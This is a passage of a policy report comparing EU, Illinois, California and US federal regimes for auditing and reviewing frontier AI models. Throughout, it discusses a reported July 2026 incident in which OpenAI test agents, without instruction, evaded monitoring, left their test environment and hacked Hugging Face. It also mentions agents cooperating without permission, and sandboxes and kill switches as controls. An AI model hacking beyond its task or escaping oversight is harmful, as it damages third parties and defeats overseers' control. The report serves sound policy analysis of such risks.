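The legal position is less clear because an unreleased research prototype did most of the hacking. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are released on the market. Several lawyers have argued that this exclusion puts OpenAI's tests outside the Commission's authority.

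The Commission disagrees in part. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading suits a regulator that wants to investigate, but it means the duties to prevent an escape would begin only after one had occurred. The AI Office could ask OpenAI in October how it had isolated its models in July, but it could not have required better isolation in June.

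A broader argument would close that gap. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that a model counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) concludes that companies cannot assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. The argument is fairly strong for a model that staff use every day to write code, but weaker for a prototype in a hacking test. The Act limits "putting into service" to use in the EU for the system's intended purpose, and a test does not obviously meet that definition.

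The code is clearer than the Act. It covers a model's whole life, including development, and counts a company's internal use of its own model as use. It also commits signatories to put sandboxes around their models, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out. That measure is aimed at the theft of a model's weights, but a sandbox that kept the weights in would also have made it harder for the agents to get out. But the code is only a way to comply with the Act, so if the Act does not apply to a test, a company that ignores the code during that test breaks no law.

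The remedies also suit released models better. The Commission cannot usefully withdraw a model that was never on the market, so its best tools against an internal model would be a request for safeguards or a fine. A fine for the July attack may not be possible, because the agents attacked three weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

In June, a month before the breach, Virkkunen said that the Act did not need updating for AI agents, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). She was right that the Act's definitions are wide enough to include agents. But it is unsettled when in a model's life the duties begin, and a court may have to decide.

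### Discretion, staff and political pressure

The code leaves much to the companies, which choose the tiers, the size of the margin and most of the monitoring methods. The word "appropriate" appears in nearly every important provision. Defenders can reply that the code often requires at least the state of the art, and that companies must justify their choices to the AI Office, which can ask for more and run its own tests. This makes an adequacy review possible, provided the AI Office is capable of carrying it out.

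Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. That is between two and seven people per company if 5 to 15 companies have systemic-risk duties, and far fewer if hundreds of models qualify. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, with higher pay and faster recruitment. They also wrote that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier", and recommended a team to do it. This may be the more important request for unforeseen hazards, since a regulator that only reads what companies send it will mostly learn about risks the companies have noticed. The office can bring in outside experts, and the European Commission has invited bids for technical help, including evaluating AI agents. Those contracts help with particular investigations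 but are a poor substitute for permanent staff who know each company.

Companies that don't sign the code make more work for that small staff. Meta still has to meet Article 55, but the AI Office must assess whatever alternative Meta offers without the code's common format. Companies have a modest reason to sign, because the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

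Industry objects to the burden of complying with the code. Latham & Watkins warned that its extensive obligations could conflict with the way companies already organise compliance. One reply is that much of the code resembles what developers had already said they would do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from companies' public documents that are relevant to the safety measures in the code's third draft. But describing a practice in a policy is easier than carrying it out and testing it, and SaferAI's low scores suggest that many companies would have to do more. The code lets small companies file shorter reports, and developers can skip some steps, including outside testing, for a model no more capable or dangerous than one already assessed.

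The Commission may also hesitate to use its powers, since most of the companies it could fine are American. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Before enforcement began, SaferAI and other groups urged the Commission to act with confidence. Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Ten weeks after enforcement began, the Commission had sent requests for information.

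## Mandatory audits in Illinois and certified auditors in California

A regulator with few specialists can have private auditors do much of the checking and make the companies pay for it. Illinois took this approach in July 2026, when it became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. California followed in September with two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one.

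### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, five days before OpenAI's agents began to compromise Hugging Face. The Illinois House had passed it unanimously, and OpenAI endorsed it, according to Mondaq. Most of the law follows SB 53, including the compute and revenue thresholds and the definition of a critical safety incident that left the July breach unreported. Its main addition is a yearly audit of each large developer, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

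The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The act creates no licence or approved list, so the developer initially decides who is competent. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these hardly exist yet for frontier AI safety.

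The developer must give the auditor access to everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are a fair precaution against leaks, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to notice that a test log from March contradicts a statement from September.

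The auditor's signed report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on safety frameworks;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements;
- the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out its framework;
- who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest;
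- the method used and the kind of information examined.

Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that copy too, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer might well redact a passage explaining how agents got around its monitoring, so the state might not see the finding it most needed.

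Only the Attorney General can sue, and penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, hiding a critical safety incident and failing to follow one's own framework. A company that skipped three yearly audits could face up to $7 million in penalties, if each missed year counted as one violation. An unfavourable report isn't a violation, though it could give the Attorney General evidence of one. The act sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

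Illinois will at least have funding for its own part of the work, because from 1 January 2027 every large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of administering the act. The agency could use that money to hire people who can judge the audits, since an emergency management office will not have handled such documents before.

### An audit against the company's own framework

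An Illinois auditor checks a developer mainly against the developer's own framework, which must address the same ten subjects as in California but need not meet any minimum standard on them. This is a compliance review, so a hazard missing from the framework will usually be missing from the audit. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check the books of large companies, but those firms check their clients' figures against accounting rules that the clients didn't write.

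Suppose a company's framework covers biological weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement, and the company promises to test for each every three months. The auditor finds from the records that staff ran the tests on time, and reports substantial compliance. That report would still be accurate if the company's AI agents had meanwhile started cooperating with one another without permission, which none of the promised tests would reveal.

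A requirement to search for new hazards would help, but the ten subjects don't include one. The closest one requires the company to describe how it revisits its framework and what triggers an update. Most of the frameworks SaferAI scored included no search for new hazards before release, and the companies that wrote them could probably pass an Illinois audit without adding one. The act also copies SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only foreseeable risks.

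An Illinois audit might still turn up an unlisted hazard. The assessment of internal controls isn't tied to any particular hazard, so an auditor can ask how a test team's concerns reach someone with the power to stop the test, whatever the team has observed. This question is meant to expose failures like OpenAI's handling of the early signs before the July breach. The audit also covers the act's ban on misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so if a company has publicly promised constant oversight of its tests, the auditor has a reason to look at the logs.

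A company could also commit in its own framework to searching for new hazards, and the auditor would then have to check that it did. But each added commitment exposes the company to a penalty of up to $3 million every time it fails to comply.

### Registration and verification in California

California's two laws, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September, concern auditors. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered" AI audit in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an audit of a developer's compliance with SB 53 would count. An outside researcher who only probes a model for new dangers probably isn't conducting a covered audit and so wouldn't need to register.

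According to Mondaq, an auditor must supply its certifications and standard operating procedure, and keep audit reports for at least ten years. It may not review its own earlier work or use anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client company for the matter under audit. Each report must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards, how it should fix any deficiencies, and what the audit's limitations were. The stated limitations are useful for unlisted hazards because they at least tell readers what the audit did not cover. According to the legislative digest that CalMatters hosts, the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case for enforcement.

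SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above registration. The agency may designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation if it has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the measures and methods for those assessments. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to submit the benchmarks and methods they intend to use. The agency must consider applicants' technical staff and independence, and must have procedures for suspending an organisation over matters such as misrepresentation or cybersecurity lapses. Designated organisations report every year on their methods and on changes in their funding.

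SB 813 doesn't require these organisations to carry out adequacy reviews, though they would be natural candidates because assessing risk is a broader skill than checking compliance. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that an earlier version counted an assessment against an "advanced safety standard" as a covered audit, alongside a check for compliance with state law. The final text dropped this and states that no developer has to engage a verification organisation or undergo an audit to operate in California.

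### What an audit is worth in a lawsuit

State Senator Jerry McNerney's original version of SB 813 offered companies a much bigger reward for certification. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill would have given civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a state-designated private body had certified. But if a certified model had then done harm in a way that no certifier had thought of, the victims might have had nobody to sue.

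The enacted law provides only that an audit performed to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Mondaq's lawyers find the phrase unclear but think courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

It could also help the other side. Suppose OpenAI had commissioned an audit in June 2026 and the auditor had found nothing wrong. OpenAI could now cite the report as evidence of care, and Attorney General Bonta could reply that the auditor never examined the test environment. If the auditor had instead warned that agents were reaching the internet, the report would be strong evidence that the company knew of the danger. Because auditors must keep their reports for ten years, a plaintiff would have a good chance of obtaining one. Some companies will therefore be tempted to commission a narrow audit or none at all.

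### The September order and the November recommendations

On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom moved their main deadlines forward by about a year. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) tells the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to start on the registry by 1 December 2027. It also asked the agency to study four stronger measures and to report by 16 November:

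- placing verification organisations on site in the laboratories of large developers, for periodic audits and evaluations;
- having developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified, against standards that a verification organisation considers adequate;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control events, such as those reported in 2026.

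Under the second measure, someone other than the developer would decide what is good enough. The order would have a state-certified verification organisation regularly test whether the kill switch worked, though press accounts often describe the switch as government-verified. Regular tests are worth having because an untested switch may fail when someone needs it. But a kill switch doesn't help a company that, like OpenAI in July, doesn't know it needs to use it.

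Four outside experts advised the agency, according to *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026). They included Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on legal and regulatory design for AI, and Rob Reich, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated the day of the deadline, and Newsom released it two days later.

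The main proposal is for the state to write baseline safety standards for developers. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the checks would cover training and development as well as release. This matters because the July breach happened during testing.

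CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further recommendations. Developers would report more safety incidents, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical ones. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design AI.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | California's November recommendations |
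|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers undergo audits? | Yes, large ones, yearly from 2028 | No | Yes, from training to deployment |
| Who may audit? | Anyone competent and financially independent | Registered auditors, from 2029; the higher designation is optional | Licensed verification organisations |
| Who picks the auditor? | The developer | The developer | Possibly the state |
| What is the yardstick? | The act and the developer's own framework | State law | State baseline standards |
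| What does the state receive? | A redacted report | Auditors' credentials and methods | Unredacted findings |

The third column would fix several weaknesses of the other two, but none of it is binding. Legislators can introduce bills starting 7 December 2026, and a bill would probably reach Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra. State standards would also be a list, so they would protect against a hazard that a company left out but the state included. Protection against a hazard that neither had thought of would depend on how freely the verifiers could investigate.

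### How deep an audit goes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. It defines a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information verify a developer's claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards. The descriptions of the levels also suggest how likely an audit at each level is to find a hazard that no framework lists.

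| Level | What the auditors can do | Feasible in early 2026? | Could they find an unlisted hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Match the best current practice, relying heavily on what the company tells them and speaking mainly about a particular system | Yes | By luck, if the system misbehaves during their tests |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole | Yes, as a near-term goal | Yes, if it has left traces in the records or some of the staff know of it |
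| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted, across more of the company's systems and processes | No | More likely than at AAL-2 |
| AAL-4 | Rule out materially significant deception by the company | No | Yes, even if the company is hiding it, but perhaps not if nobody has noticed it |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. Below AAL-2, an auditor would find an unlisted hazard mostly by luck. Employees may know about a hazard that their company's framework omits, and an auditor who can interview them may hear about it, whereas one who receives only a finished model and test scores will not. In October, METR reported that outside researchers with deep access to OpenAI had found gaps in the company's internal monitoring of its agents.

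The higher levels help most when a company is dishonest rather than ignorant. Even at AAL-4, an auditor who had established that a company was concealing nothing would still have to think of a hazard the company had missed, or find it by chance.

So the auditor's freedom matters as much as the assurance level. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests and criteria, and to change an audit's scope as issues come up. They name four kinds of risk for auditors to cover, one of which is unintended behaviour. That category is wide enough to include agents that attack a stranger's computers to do well on a test, even if nobody had predicted such attacks. The Illinois act gives auditors access that might support an AAL-2 audit, but the audit it requires is about compliance. An auditor who noticed something odd outside the framework could mention it but would have no duty to pursue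 it.

Illinois requires only one audit a year, but the paper warns that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, that findings lapse when those conditions change, and that new reviews follow a major release or a serious incident.

### Private auditors and their clients

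Auditors have a reason not to upset clients who choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the work continues, CalMatters reported. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. It proposes a central body to accredit evaluators and fund their work.

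Illinois bans tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result but doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to prevent this, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises American accounting firms. California's advisers suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself. That is probably the most effective of these remedies, because an auditor would no longer need to please the company to be hired again.

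Advocates of private audits answer that reputation keeps auditors honest. The Transparency Coalition cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company whose fraud came to light in 2001. But the example also weakens their argument, since the prospect of ruin didn't stop Andersen from signing. Reputation is probably an even weaker check on hazards that nobody has listed, because an auditor that misses one can truthfully say it did everything the law required.

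Qualified auditors are also scarce. Mondaq cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Illinois requires audits of companies, not models, which will limit the number of audits, but each one needs specialists whom the developers also want to hire. Some of the best-qualified groups already work for the developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire, one of the four, will help OpenAI debug its models during training. Under California's rule against reviewing one's own work, Goodfire could hardly audit the same training afterwards. The law also treats licensed accountants as meeting some of its independence and reporting requirements. Accountants are plentiful and know how to check records, but few could tell whether a test had revealed everything a model can do.

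The case for private capacity is still strong. Brundage and colleagues argue that governments can't be relied on alone for the necessary expertise, staff and speed, and the EU's evaluation unit has 36 people, which supports their argument. Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the answer. Government examiners also come under political pressure. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that officials at the federal government's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to the White House.

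Private auditors also have an advantage in dealing with unforeseen hazards because one firm can work for several developers. An auditor that had seen agents escape at OpenAI, for example, could have told Anthropic to search its own test records weeks earlier than it did. But Illinois lets a developer bind its auditor to confidentiality, so the auditor might not be free to explain why it wanted the search.

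## The US federal government's voluntary pre-release review

Since August 2026, the federal government has had a framework for testing the most capable AI models before release. Its testers may know more about hacking than any private auditor, but developers choose whether to take part. The White House has also kept the criteria secret, whereas Illinois publishes the rules for its audits, even though much of each report may stay confidential.

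### How the review works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave three agencies 60 days to design the review: the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks.

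A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's hacking ability on a classified benchmark, and the NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether it is over the threshold. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose those partners. The 30 days may therefore come well before public release. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

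A developer has less say over whether its model gets the label than over whether the government gets access to the model. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, as warning that the NSA decides on the label through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Officials don't have to tell the developer the result. But the NSA would struggle to run its benchmark on an unreleased model without the developer's help, so the warning applies mainly to models already on the market.

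An earlier outline gave the government 90 days, and Trump postponed the signing when industry raised concerns about overregulation (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). A White House official said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Staff went over it with selected companies on 4 August, but only participants would receive the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

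Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments that log access in detail. The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and Nolan pointed out that this excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

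In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that he did not say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased model.

### What a classified test can find

Public tests become less informative over time. A model has scored 100% on Cybench, and published test questions can end up in developers' training data. Developers can't prepare a model for a test they have never seen, so a classified benchmark should stay informative for longer.

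The NSA can also run tests that private testers can't, using information that only it has. For example, it could have a model attack a copy of a military network, or software with a flaw that the agency has kept secret. If the model found the flaw, officials would learn that anyone else with the model might find it too. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reported that the NSA was already using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

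Secret knowledge also helps officials judge how serious a discovery is. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies did not name the affected systems or connect the work to the pre-release review. But a government that knows where its secrets depend on a particular cipher is well placed to judge how serious such a discovery is.

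A benchmark of hacking ability still measures only one hazard, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping people make pathogens might never count as covered. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* similarly complained that the leaked contents did not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety. A test of how well a model hacks on command also can't show whether it will attack a stranger's computers without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

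The review would probably have missed the July breach for another reason. The model responsible for most of the hacking was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so there was no release date to count back 30 days from. The breach also involved many agents working together, and De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that reviews of individual models can't capture risks that emerge when many agents interact and share tools.

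The month of access could be more useful than the benchmark, because skilled testers with a launch-ready model and no fixed script might well find a hazard that nobody had listed. The White House has not disclosed whether the framework gives them time to explore.

### An expert inspector without a right of entry

The NSA has the expertise to judge how well a model hacks, but the order gives it no right to see a model that a developer wants to withhold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to participate, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The president could not lawfully have required permits without statutory authority, as Just Security explained. A bill that two members of Congress introduced in November would provide that authority.

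A developer also can't tell before training a model whether the review will cover it. De Mooy compares this with export controls, under which the government kept its assessment methods classified but published thresholds, such as encryption key length, that let companies work out their obligations. The same approach could work for AI if officials described the abilities that trigger a review and kept the test secret.

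The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outsider can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on money from AI developers, assess the standards. It also calls for published criteria for trusted partners. About 100 organisations had access by early August, according to De Mooy, with no public account of how they qualified.

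The order doesn't say what should happen if the testers find something alarming or the 30 days run out. De Mooy would let the developer release the model at that point unless the government invoked a specific legal power, gave its reasons in writing, and allowed an appeal. The order itself creates no rights enforceable in court.

Public evidence about federal testing has also shrunk. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already ran a voluntary testing programme with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had published some of its findings. In June, after reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who supported the NSA's role, asked the administration to let it continue where possible (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). In November the Associated Press reported that the renamed centre had stopped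 publishing research and had no permanent head. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

### Has the administration blocked releases?

In August, the policy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claimed in the executive summary of *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The summary gives no examples, but journalists and other researchers have documented three relevant cases.

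In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations access to the Mythos preview, which about 50 already had, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

The second case was much more drastic. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public model derived from it. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both for every customer worldwide. A tip from Amazon about how users could get around Fable 5's safeguards reportedly prompted the controls, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had strengthened its filters and agreed to work with officials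 on security. Mythos 5 returned only for some American organisations.

On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the public. Sam Altman said the government had asked for this and called it "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed a day later. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not want this kind of government access to become the "long-term default".

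ARI is right about the criteria, because the government had published none. Even in the Fable case, where the reported problem was specific, no rule set out how strong a model's safeguards had to be. But "preventing releases" overstates what these cases show. The first involved a restricted preview, the second the withdrawal of a model already on sale, and the third a 13-day delay to a public launch. All three also came before the framework was complete, so they are evidence about an improvised process. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra even though the model had reached the highest level on the company's own scale for hacking.

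People who usually disagree about regulation think the review amounts to licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI accepted the government's request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Their account of the pressure on companies is persuasive. A developer that declines a review breaks no rule, but it knows the government can use a different law to take its product off the market. Declining therefore has a consequence, though no one has defined when it applies.

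This discretion is useful against a hazard that nobody anticipated. The government acted on a weakness in Fable 5 within ten days of signing the order, without waiting for a rule that described the weakness. But other developers can't learn from a decision if they never see the reasons for it. Outsiders also can't tell whether a decision was made for safety or out of a grudge, and the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models.

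### The argument over secrecy

The White House declined to comment when Axios asked about its plan not to publish. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defended the plan, arguing that the review mainly gives the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway, and that there isn't much of a standard to hide because nobody can yet certify a model as safe. It acknowledged that the government does not approve medicines or test cars in secret.

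Critics on both left and right want the framework published. ARI said in August, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objected that large companies had read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out. The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism because a president could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's without explaining either decision. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the reviews, where people can question them.

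There is a good case for keeping test questions secret, but a much weaker one for withholding other information about the reviews. Publishing the length of a review, the number of models reviewed or the kinds of outcome would not help anyone cheat.

On 16 October the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing, which suggests they can make such work public when they choose. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the central term, "SI control incident", covers cases where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) The definition doesn't require injury or specify a type of attack, so it fits the July breach. A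 separate category covers near misses. The agencies also tell developers to design controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, much as the NRC tells nuclear plants to assume a loss of power. California could use these definitions for SB 53, but on their own they don't require anyone to report anything.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Five of the executives represented AI developers: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). The sixth was Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but is not among the reported signatories.

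Trump defended voluntary rules that day, saying he would never stifle a technology in which America had a large lead. He added that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The order had told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Criminal law works well against a hacker who directs an agent, but it is harder to apply to a company whose agent attacked someone without instructions, because hacking offences generally require intent.

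The accord's first commitment is to "robust internal controls" that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls must also "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). This promise, which OpenAI's July breach would have violated, is broader than SB 53's definition of an incident because it applies during training and doesn't depend on anyone being hurt.

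| Commitment | What an outsider could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Whether a model has entered another organisation's systems, if someone notices | Whether the controls were "robust" beforehand |
| Internal team to check the controls | Whether the team exists | What it found |
| Independent external auditor or evaluator | Whether the company hired one | What the auditor could see, and what standard it applied |
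| Independent board committee | Who sits on it | Whether it acted on the reports |

NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that the accord sets no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors. Reports go to the company's own board. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The Associated Press reported that by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

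The accord may still have some legal effect through state law. California is already suing OpenAI over its public statements about testing, and if a signatory never set up the controls it promised, an attorney general could cite that promise in a similar suit.

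## Proposals for resident examiners and emergency orders

In August 2026 ARI, the policy nonprofit that had criticised the secrecy of the federal government's voluntary review, proposed a law that would make federal examination compulsory. The law would station government examiners inside frontier developers and let senior officials halt a dangerous activity immediately. Banks and nuclear plants already have resident examiners or inspectors, so we can judge the idea partly by how it has worked there.

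### Whom the law would cover

ARI's law would apply to a developer that has trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The spending test would cover a well-funded company that has no sales yet, whereas SB 53's heavier duties depend on revenue. Because a developer must meet both conditions, the law would not cover a dangerous model that was cheap to train. ARI accepts that computation is an imperfect measure and wants the regulator to eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do.

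Each developer's safety framework would have to address five domains:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- hacking;
- automated AI research;
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence operations;
- autonomy, which includes loss of control.

For each of the five domains, the developer would explain how it tests and why its methods are sufficient. It would also state the thresholds at which it must act and when it must notify the government. Congress would write the five domains into the statute, so the regulator could add domains but not drop one, as OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025.

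### Standards that can only rise

The regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks and revise them periodically, drawing on companies' published commitments, government analysis, independent research and its examiners' findings. A standard could not fall below the level already set, but ARI would let the regulator relax a technical rule if safety science improved and the public's margin of safety did not shrink.

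This would stop companies from quietly weakening their promises. But it is hard to apply unless a standard sets a number, such as a minimum length for outside testing. To decide whether a relaxed rule leaves the same margin of safety, the regulator would have to estimate the risk under both versions, and nobody can yet do that reliably. Officials may also be reluctant to try an ambitious rule if they can't reverse it.

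The standards would address only demonstrated abilities and conduct, so they would always lag behind the newest hazards. ARI relies on its examiners to address hazards the standards do not yet cover.

### What the examiners would do

Federal staff would review every covered developer for both compliance and adequacy. Accredited private firms might later share the compliance work, but the government would never delegate the judgment of whether a framework is good enough. Some federal staff would test the models, and a separate standing team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine how the company works. These roles complement each other because testers can find that a model crossed a threshold and the company did nothing, while examiners can find that the company never ran the test.

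Developers would also report every quarter on how far they have automated their own AI research. ARI worries that automation could speed up progress so much that the standards can't keep pace. The reports, modeled on the financial filings of American public companies, would state the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of the results that people check. Developers would have to report any material change within four business days.

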